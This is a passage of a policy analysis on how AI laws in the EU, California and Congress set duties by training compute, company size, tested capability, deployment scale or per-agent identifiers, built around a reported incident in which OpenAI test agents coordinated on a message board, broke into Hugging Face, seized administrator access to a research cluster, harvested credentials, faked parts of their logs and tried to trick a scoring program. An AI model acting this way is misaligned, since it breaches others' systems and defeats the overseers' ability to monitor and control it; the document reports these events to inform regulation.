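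OpenAI found that the agents had divided the work among themselves. Some looked for security flaws, others searched for passwords and other credentials, and others handled coordination. Some left their own tasks to collect access that might be useful to the group. In one exchange, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems after reasoning that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that came from other agents.

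KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July. By then the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster that day. OpenAI began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the research model's weights.

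The investigators examined records only up to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for what the agents did inside its network over the next six days. The company has an interest in how those events are presented, although what it has published is not flattering.

Even if a law counted inference compute, the agents would have added very little to the total. If the 1,200 agents had run without a break from 7 to 13 July, at the size and speed in the earlier example, they would have used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the EU threshold of 10^25. The true figure could be quite different, since OpenAI hasn't published the model's size and says that the agents mainly responsible used an unusually large amount of reasoning, but it would have to be more than 300 times higher to reach the threshold.

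### An abandoned wiki

Four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had also been storing results and leaving hints for later agents outside the company, on DseWiki, a German site for software developers. They counted 3,103 agents and 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Some of the agents also probed the site for security flaws.

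Each agent made fewer than five edits on average, and a person looking at any one of them would have seen some odd text on a disused website. The pattern was visible only to someone who looked at thousands of edits together. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found the pattern, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught.

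### Failures that need more than one agent

Hammond and colleagues (2025) described this kind of problem before it happened. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divides the ways groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in one another's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways the people responsible for them don't want.

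The break-in was mainly a case of collusion, since agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart cooperated to defeat its test. It also included some miscoordination, as when one group of agents blocked a queue that others needed and ignored requests to pause.

Hammond and colleagues also warned of emergent agency, in which a group of agents has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. The July evidence for new abilities is fairly strong, since OpenAI judged that the agents achieved far more by sharing discoveries and pooling computing power than any one of them might have alone. The evidence for new goals is weaker. Some agents called themselves a "swarm" and worked for the group instead of on their own tasks, but OpenAI also described a disorderly crowd of agents that often interfered with each other.

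### What rules on the weights miss

Neither law routinely requires a developer to tell the authorities how many copies of a model it is running. The AI Office can ask, but it has to know to ask. California's form for reporting a critical safety incident must cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could complete every part without mentioning whether the incident involved one agent or 700.

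The requirement in the EU's Code of Practice to test under realistic conditions poses a harder problem. OpenAI's tests were meant to keep agents apart, so an evaluator copying the intended conditions would have tested them one at a time. The results would have been accurate for an isolated agent but badly wrong for what OpenAI was actually running. An evaluation of the weights would have predicted the break-in only if evaluators had given agents a chance to find each other and observed what they did.

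Responsibility is also divided when the agents run on different companies' models. Suppose a logistics firm builds a service from three providers' models, and the agents begin to share customers' data in a way nobody intended. Each provider has assessed its own model and can see only that model's requests. The firm can see the whole exchange, but unless it trained or heavily modified a model, it has none of the duties that either law places on model developers.

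Harm can also fall outside the reporting duties when it is spread across many copies. Suppose 5,000 copies of a model, all working for different businesses, each cause a $300,000 loss because of the same flaw in the weights. The losses total $1.5 billion, but SB 53's damage threshold applies to a single incident. A court might treat the losses as one incident if the copies had coordinated, but is less likely to do so if they failed independently, even though the flaw was the same.

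EU law does better here because its definition of systemic risk covers negative effects that can spread at scale. A provider that foresaw a flaw shared by the copies would have to assess and reduce that risk, even if each loss was small. But the reporting duty applies to serious incidents, so thousands of minor ones may go unreported.

### Which duties applied, and who filed a report

OpenAI provides systemic-risk models in the EU and has signed the Code. Whether its duties covered the break-in is disputed, because the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and the research model chiefly responsible never was. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were arguing that the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*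 that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The research exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan described as OpenAI's flagship. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private data from the site into a public dataset. The exemption covers research only before a model is placed on the market, so if Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI's duties for it should have continued during internal tests.

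The Commission could even make a similar argument about the research model. If Internal Model 1 came from the same large pre-training run as a model already on the European market, the two would share a lifecycle. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published which pre-training run Internal Model 1 came from.

The Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the break-in, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no details, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI filed a formal report under Article 55 or sent a less formal message. His statement came two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so it doesn't contradict Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a blog post.

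OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki. Regnier confirmed this in September but wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the law requires reporting "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

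The seriousness of each incident doesn't easily explain these choices. The use of the wiki led to a formal report, although nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from it. The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, so a provider whose model misbehaves without harming anyone has no obvious deadline. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report borderline cases, but it doesn't tell them which cases they must report.

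Euronews has since reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to Constantin, who hadn't independently verified the report. If the Commission takes either case further, a court may eventually have to decide whether testing falls under the Act.

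In California, the break-in didn't lead to a report under SB 53, because state officials judged that it fell below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also doubted that the law required one, mainly because the break-in may not have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same words as California, so the same uncertainty exists in all three states.

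Some of California's other duties didn't depend on an incident. If the research model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI had to follow its published framework when using it internally and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one mentioned agents that communicated without permission. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. SB 53 didn't require that contact.

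Mission Local reported that SB 53's reporting duty also didn't cover the wiki incident or the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Together, these cases involved three of the largest American developers and thousands of running copies.

### Recalling hosted and downloaded copies

A provider that hosts its own model can stop every copy on its servers. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights this way, since nobody outside the company was supposed to have them. The more widely a provider has distributed a model, the more people have to cooperate in a recall.

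| Where the copies run | Who can stop them | What could remain after a recall |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own servers | The provider | Stolen copies |
| A cloud company's servers | The cloud company, at the provider's request | Copies that run until the company acts |
| A customer's own machines | The customer, usually under a contract | Files that the customer fails to delete |
| Machines of people who downloaded the weights | Each of those people | Every copy that somebody chooses to keep |

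The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model in any of these cases. For an open-weight model, the provider can delete the files from its own website and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same. This would make the model harder to find, but anyone who already has the weights could still run them, and a fine on the provider wouldn't affect those copies.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as free and open-source under the Act only if its provider guarantees not to use intellectual property rights to restrict its use. A provider that promises this gives up the most obvious legal means of making people stop using the model, though the licence may include proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would significantly endanger the public.

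The provider may also check people's identity before they download the model, so it could keep a list of people to contact if something went wrong. But the licence has to let people pass the model on, and the list would be incomplete as soon as someone did.

A provider in the systemic-risk tier gets no exemption for an open-source release, so it would lose none by choosing a stricter licence that ended the right to use the model after a recall. Honest companies would probably delete their copies, but a criminal group wouldn't, and the provider would have to find the group before it could enforce the licence.

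Protecting the weights, one of the strongest parts of both laws, also does nothing once a developer has published them. Anyone with enough processors can then run 1,200 or 8,000 copies without a host that could notice unusual activity and shut them down. Someone who runs the model unmodified isn't its provider under the EU Act, and California's law doesn't apply to them either. Ordinary criminal law still applies if the copies break into something.

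OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its research model soon. Having just lost control of a closed model, OpenAI has reason to stress that others will catch up, but Epoch's finding that open models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months supports the forecast. Evaluations before release matter more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the provider can't correct a mistake in every copy afterwards.

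### SB 1047's shutdown duty

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. If a developer ran 8,000 copies in its own data centre and strangers ran 2,000 from downloaded weights, the developer would only have needed to be able to stop the 8,000.

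Without that limit, a developer could have complied only by keeping its weights private, so the bill would in effect have banned open-weight releases. The limit was a sensible concession, but it meant the duty would have done least about the copies that are hardest to stop.

OpenAI controlled all the known copies in the Hugging Face break-in, so a full shutdown could have stopped them. But the company could already halt its own test runs, and it began doing so the day its monitoring raised the alarm. For the two months before that, it did not understand what its agents were doing. A legal duty to have a shutdown switch would have shortened the incident only if it had also led OpenAI to watch the agents more closely.

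The switch also has to stay out of the agents' reach. On the day OpenAI began to stop the tests, its agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If California adopts a "kill switch", the independent checks on it would need to cover cases like this, where the copies the developer wants to stop have gained control of some of the machines that run them.

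## Proposals to key duties to something other than training compute

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face by working in large numbers, with tools and a shared message board, none of which changes the number of operations used in training. Legislators, researchers and AI companies have suggested four other triggers for legal duties: the size of the company, what a model can do in tests, how widely it runs, and each running agent. The table compares them with training compute.

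| Trigger | Known before release? | Responds to many copies? | Can outsiders check it? | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | No | Partly, from logs and cloud records | Efficient models, heavy inference, cheap modifications |
| Company's spending or revenue | Yes, before training starts | Not as a trigger, though the duties can cover them | Mostly, from accounts | Developers with small budgets, and people running someone else's weights |
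| Tested capability | Only once there is a model to test | Only if testers run agents in groups | Only with access to the model and good tools | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Scale of deployment | Only for use inside the company | Yes | Partly, from hosting companies | A few very capable copies, and open weights on private machines |
| Each running agent | Only for agents inside the company | Yes | Yes, by any site that the agent visits, if it identifies itself | Agents with no identifier or a stolen one |

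### The size of the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They would also consider a trigger based on compute spending alone.

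Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a drug that has left the factory riskier. A bank's product can go from safe to risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Rules about a model's properties don't cover a developer that lets a rival state steal a valuable training method, fails to screen an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolishes the committee that was supposed to prevent both.

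The same reasoning applies to models that work together. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own assessment, but the pair could be dangerous. They also ask why dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel should count as safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. If the duties attach to the company, it has to account for all of its models together.

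Such a rule would also end many arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer report, at regular intervals, any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not anyone would call the result a new model.

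A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators are already familiar with this tactic, and banking law, for instance, treats firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so a sudden reorganisation by one of them would be obvious.

The objection that a spending threshold covers too few developers is harder to answer. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, companies that spend far less than $1 billion will have them. The company imagined earlier, which sells a team of four models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, would have spent only about $22 million on processor time at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Unless its other research cost far more, it would fall outside this rule, as it does the EU's. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading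 firms will still create risks of their own, which justify special rules for them, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they have no very good answer on how to regulate everyone behind the frontier.

### Revenue, spending and the state laws

SB 53 already uses company size, but only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three with a federal draft and describes the draft's definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" as largely aligned with the states'.

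New York's RAISE Act as first introduced covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered any model that a developer distilled from one of these, however little compute the distillation took. A later text, also published by the New York State Senate, has no cost condition or distillation clause in its definition and uses almost the same words as California's. The change made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but it removed the only one of these definitions that plainly covered a small model trained on a large one's outputs.

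Two federal proposals also combine compute with money. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 threshold and sorts developers into tiers by size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the higher tiers depend on AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including spending by affiliates. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, gives the dollar figures and also reports a revenue condition. Anthropic (2026) proposed the other in a June policy framework, with a lower compute threshold.

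Suppose a laboratory has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model. Each year it spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on research and earns $10 million.

| Law or proposal | Compute condition | Money condition | Does it cover the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Yes |
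| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | No |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Yes |

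Revenue is a worse measure of danger than AI research spending, because a laboratory can build a very capable model long before it sells anything. But revenue is easier to check. A company with many businesses has to decide which engineers and processors count as AI research, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it decided honestly. The FRONTIER Act appears to require that a company exceed both thresholds, which would let a well-funded laboratory with no products stay out of the higher tiers. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point because exceeding either threshold is enough, though a company that already exceeds both loses nothing by proposing them.

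### Tested capability

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for "mandatory" and "capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to start-ups. Under this proposal, a laboratory's resources would still help determine whether it is covered, and capability would determine its duties.

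A trigger based on a model's capabilities comes closest to what worries legislators. Koessler and colleagues rated capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. Such a trigger would cover DeepSeek-R1, a distilled model or a dangerous protein model as readily as a very large general-purpose model, if somebody ran the right test. In its framework, Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says a capability threshold may eventually make sense. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, write a definition based on capabilities and keep it up to date.

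Nobody has written that definition yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the central requirements of the detailed plan OpenAI published in June rely on evaluation methods that don't exist. Even for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, there is no agreed way to measure what a model can do. Under the plan, CAISI would develop the methods later, with the companies it was measuring. The institute compared this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident.

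Lehane replies that waiting too long is the greater risk, and that Congress should act and then improve the rules. His argument would be more persuasive if OpenAI's plan didn't also override state laws. The institute warned that Congress might remove the working state rules before the federal tests were ready.

Even with better methods, a score would depend on the harness as well as the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on the same puzzle test showed. If a law had set its threshold at 80 per cent on that test, Astra would have been below it with one harness and above it with the other. A regulator would have to specify the harness along with the test, and revise both whenever developers improved their software.

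Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and might then behave better than they would in ordinary use or deliberately do badly on a task they could manage. The agents in the July break-in instead spent days trying to get a scoring program to accept false answers. A test can therefore understate or overstate what a model can do, and the regulator may not know which without reading the model's working.

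Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability triggers the duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. The public currently learns much of what it knows about these risks from the companies' own research, so a rule that discouraged that research could leave everyone worse off.

A compute threshold is easy to check early. If every model above it must be tested, a developer can't avoid the duties by not testing, and the results can then determine which safeguards the model needs. Koessler and colleagues proposed this order, and the EU's Code of Practice roughly follows it. For models below the threshold, a regulator could do some of the testing itself. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as R1, so the AI Office wouldn't need the company's cooperation, but it would get the results only after thousands of other people had downloaded the model.

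The supply of outside testers is another limit. California's auditing law, AB 1405, gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set up its registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law covers audits of a company's internal controls and processes, not tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Scale of deployment

A law could also impose duties once a model's inference compute, number of users, or number of running agents exceeds a threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this with user counts for online platforms, while the AI Act uses them only as criteria for designation.

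The main reason to base duties on the number of running copies is that harm from a given flaw grows with use. Such a rule also would not require a theory of which abilities emerge at which size. If the count included a company's internal use, the rule would cover models the company never releases, such as the research model behind the July break-in.

Pre-training rules, as Caputo (2025) describes them, let regulators track computing resources and roughly predict what a model will be able to do. A threshold on inference compute would be familiar to regulators and would still let them track resources, since large data centres are hard to hide. But they could infer very little about what a model is doing from the amount of compute it uses in a week.

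No weekly threshold would have covered the 1,200 agents in the July break-in without also covering a retailer running 1,200 similar copies day and night to answer customers' emails.

One reply is to count only agents that can communicate with one another or act on outside systems. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working alone, so an honest report from the company would have listed zero cooperating agents. A better reply is to count every agent that one operator runs at once and impose only light duties above a threshold. An operator above the threshold might have to report its number of copies to a regulator, keep their logs, and watch for messages between them. The retailer could do that with little trouble, and someone at OpenAI would have been responsible for noticing the message board in May.

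Hosting companies could confirm some of these numbers, because they know how many processors each customer uses. They couldn't confirm the number of agents without seeing the customer's software, and an operator could divide its agents among several hosts. Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model on private machines. A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly, as falling inference prices let smaller firms run more copies.

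A scale threshold works best on top of a compute filter or a capability test, because ten thousand copies of a leading model with internet access probably need special attention, but that many copies of a weak model that sorts photographs do not.

### Each running agent

The fourth proposal attaches duties to the agent itself. Alan Chan and colleagues set out the main tools in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024): identifiers that show which agent is acting, monitoring while it acts, and logs of what it did. A registration scheme would add an official record of who is responsible for each identifier.

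In a simple version, a company that starts an agent gets an identifier for it, linked to the company and to the model the agent runs on. The agent presents the identifier whenever it uses a website or another company's service, which records it with each request. If something goes wrong, an investigator can trace the agent to the company and look for other agents that the company runs or that use the same model.

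OpenAI's agents filled the German site DseWiki with notes. If every agent there had carried an identifier, the site's administrator could have sorted the changes by operator and seen that thousands came from one company. Researchers would not have had to piece the pattern together afterwards. The other three triggers give no information to the people affected by the agents.

Identifiers would also make it easier to hold someone liable, because a victim can't sue until they know whose agent harmed them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), two bills would let people sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act.

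One objection is that criminals won't register. Someone running a stolen or downloaded model can leave the identifier off, and an agent that has learned to collect passwords, as some did in July, could also collect another agent's identifier. Sites could refuse agents that don't identify themselves, at least for payments, logins and other sensitive actions. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would instead reward verified agents with access to major online platforms. Neither measure helps much on an open website, where an unidentified agent may look just like a person and making everyone prove that they are human would deprive ordinary visitors of their privacy.

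Logs have a related weakness, because METR found that the July agents had faked parts of their own logs. A useful log therefore has to be kept where the agent can't write to it, such as on the systems of the host or of a site the agent visited. Even then, nobody outside OpenAI would have seen the agents' message board until the agents left the company's internal network, where the board was kept.

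For hosted models, the least burdensome option may be to make the provider issue the identifiers, since it already knows which model each agent uses and which customer is paying. The duty could fall only on providers of models above a compute threshold, so small developers would not have to build a registry. Open-weight models would again be left out, because their developers don't know who is running them.

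An agent's actions can also trigger a duty. Lehane wants companies to notify another organisation promptly in writing if, during development or testing, their models get round its security and materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential data. The duty would have no threshold for deaths or damage. In July, such a notice would have reached Hugging Face after it had already shut down the intrusion, but SB 53 did not require one.

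### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. The bill's duties would increase with size. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and the very largest would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to assess them continuously (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). An under secretary at the Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules.

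The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes in its compute total the original run and any later "substantial modification" that the developer applies to a preceding model. The term in California's law is "material modification". Like California's definition, the bill's leaves unclear how to treat synthetic data or distillation.

Its strongest power also depends on the 10^26 threshold, because that power covers only frontier models. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order against internal use would apply to every copy in the company's data centres, and no current American law provides for such an order.

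Anthropic has circulated a competing draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

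David Sacks, a technology investor, objected that the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Many models have passed that threshold, so he is right about the number on its own. But if the bill keeps the revenue and spending test from Anthropic's framework, it would not cover a start-up until the company's yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or its yearly research budget passed $1 billion.

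The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, relies on capability instead of training compute. Crowell & Moring list some of its criteria for superintelligence: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The models that broke into Hugging Face would already qualify if any one of these were enough. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could argue for years over whether its model meets the shutdown criterion.

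*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risk. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The White House, Sacramento and Brussels

The Trump administration has been deciding on model releases case by case. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary, while HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Such controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models from 12 June to 30 June. *Responsible Innovation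 at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". This discretion lets officials respond to a dangerous model whatever its training compute, but developers can't know in advance what will be allowed, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats rival developers alike.

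The US executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The body could set thresholds for tests or agents faster than Congress can. Critics fear that the industry would capture it, and Lawfare recommends designing its governance and its relationship with the supervising agency carefully to reduce that risk.

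In California, the proposals Newsom put to his experts in September concerned verification, shutdown and incident reporting, and none would replace the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's request to the state in August would change when the duties apply. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation as well as after deployment. Such monitoring would have covered the period in which OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes, but only for a model that had already passed the compute threshold.

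The EU has less need of a new law, because the AI Act already defines the tier by capability and uses compute only to presume that capability. In advice the Commission has published, Erben and colleagues would keep compute as the first filter and raise the threshold to 10^26, while Pacchiardi and colleagues would judge modified models by how far their measured behaviour had changed. The second proposal would require the agreed benchmarks that Article 51 calls for, but the Commission planned to set aside its work on systemic-risk criteria in 2026.
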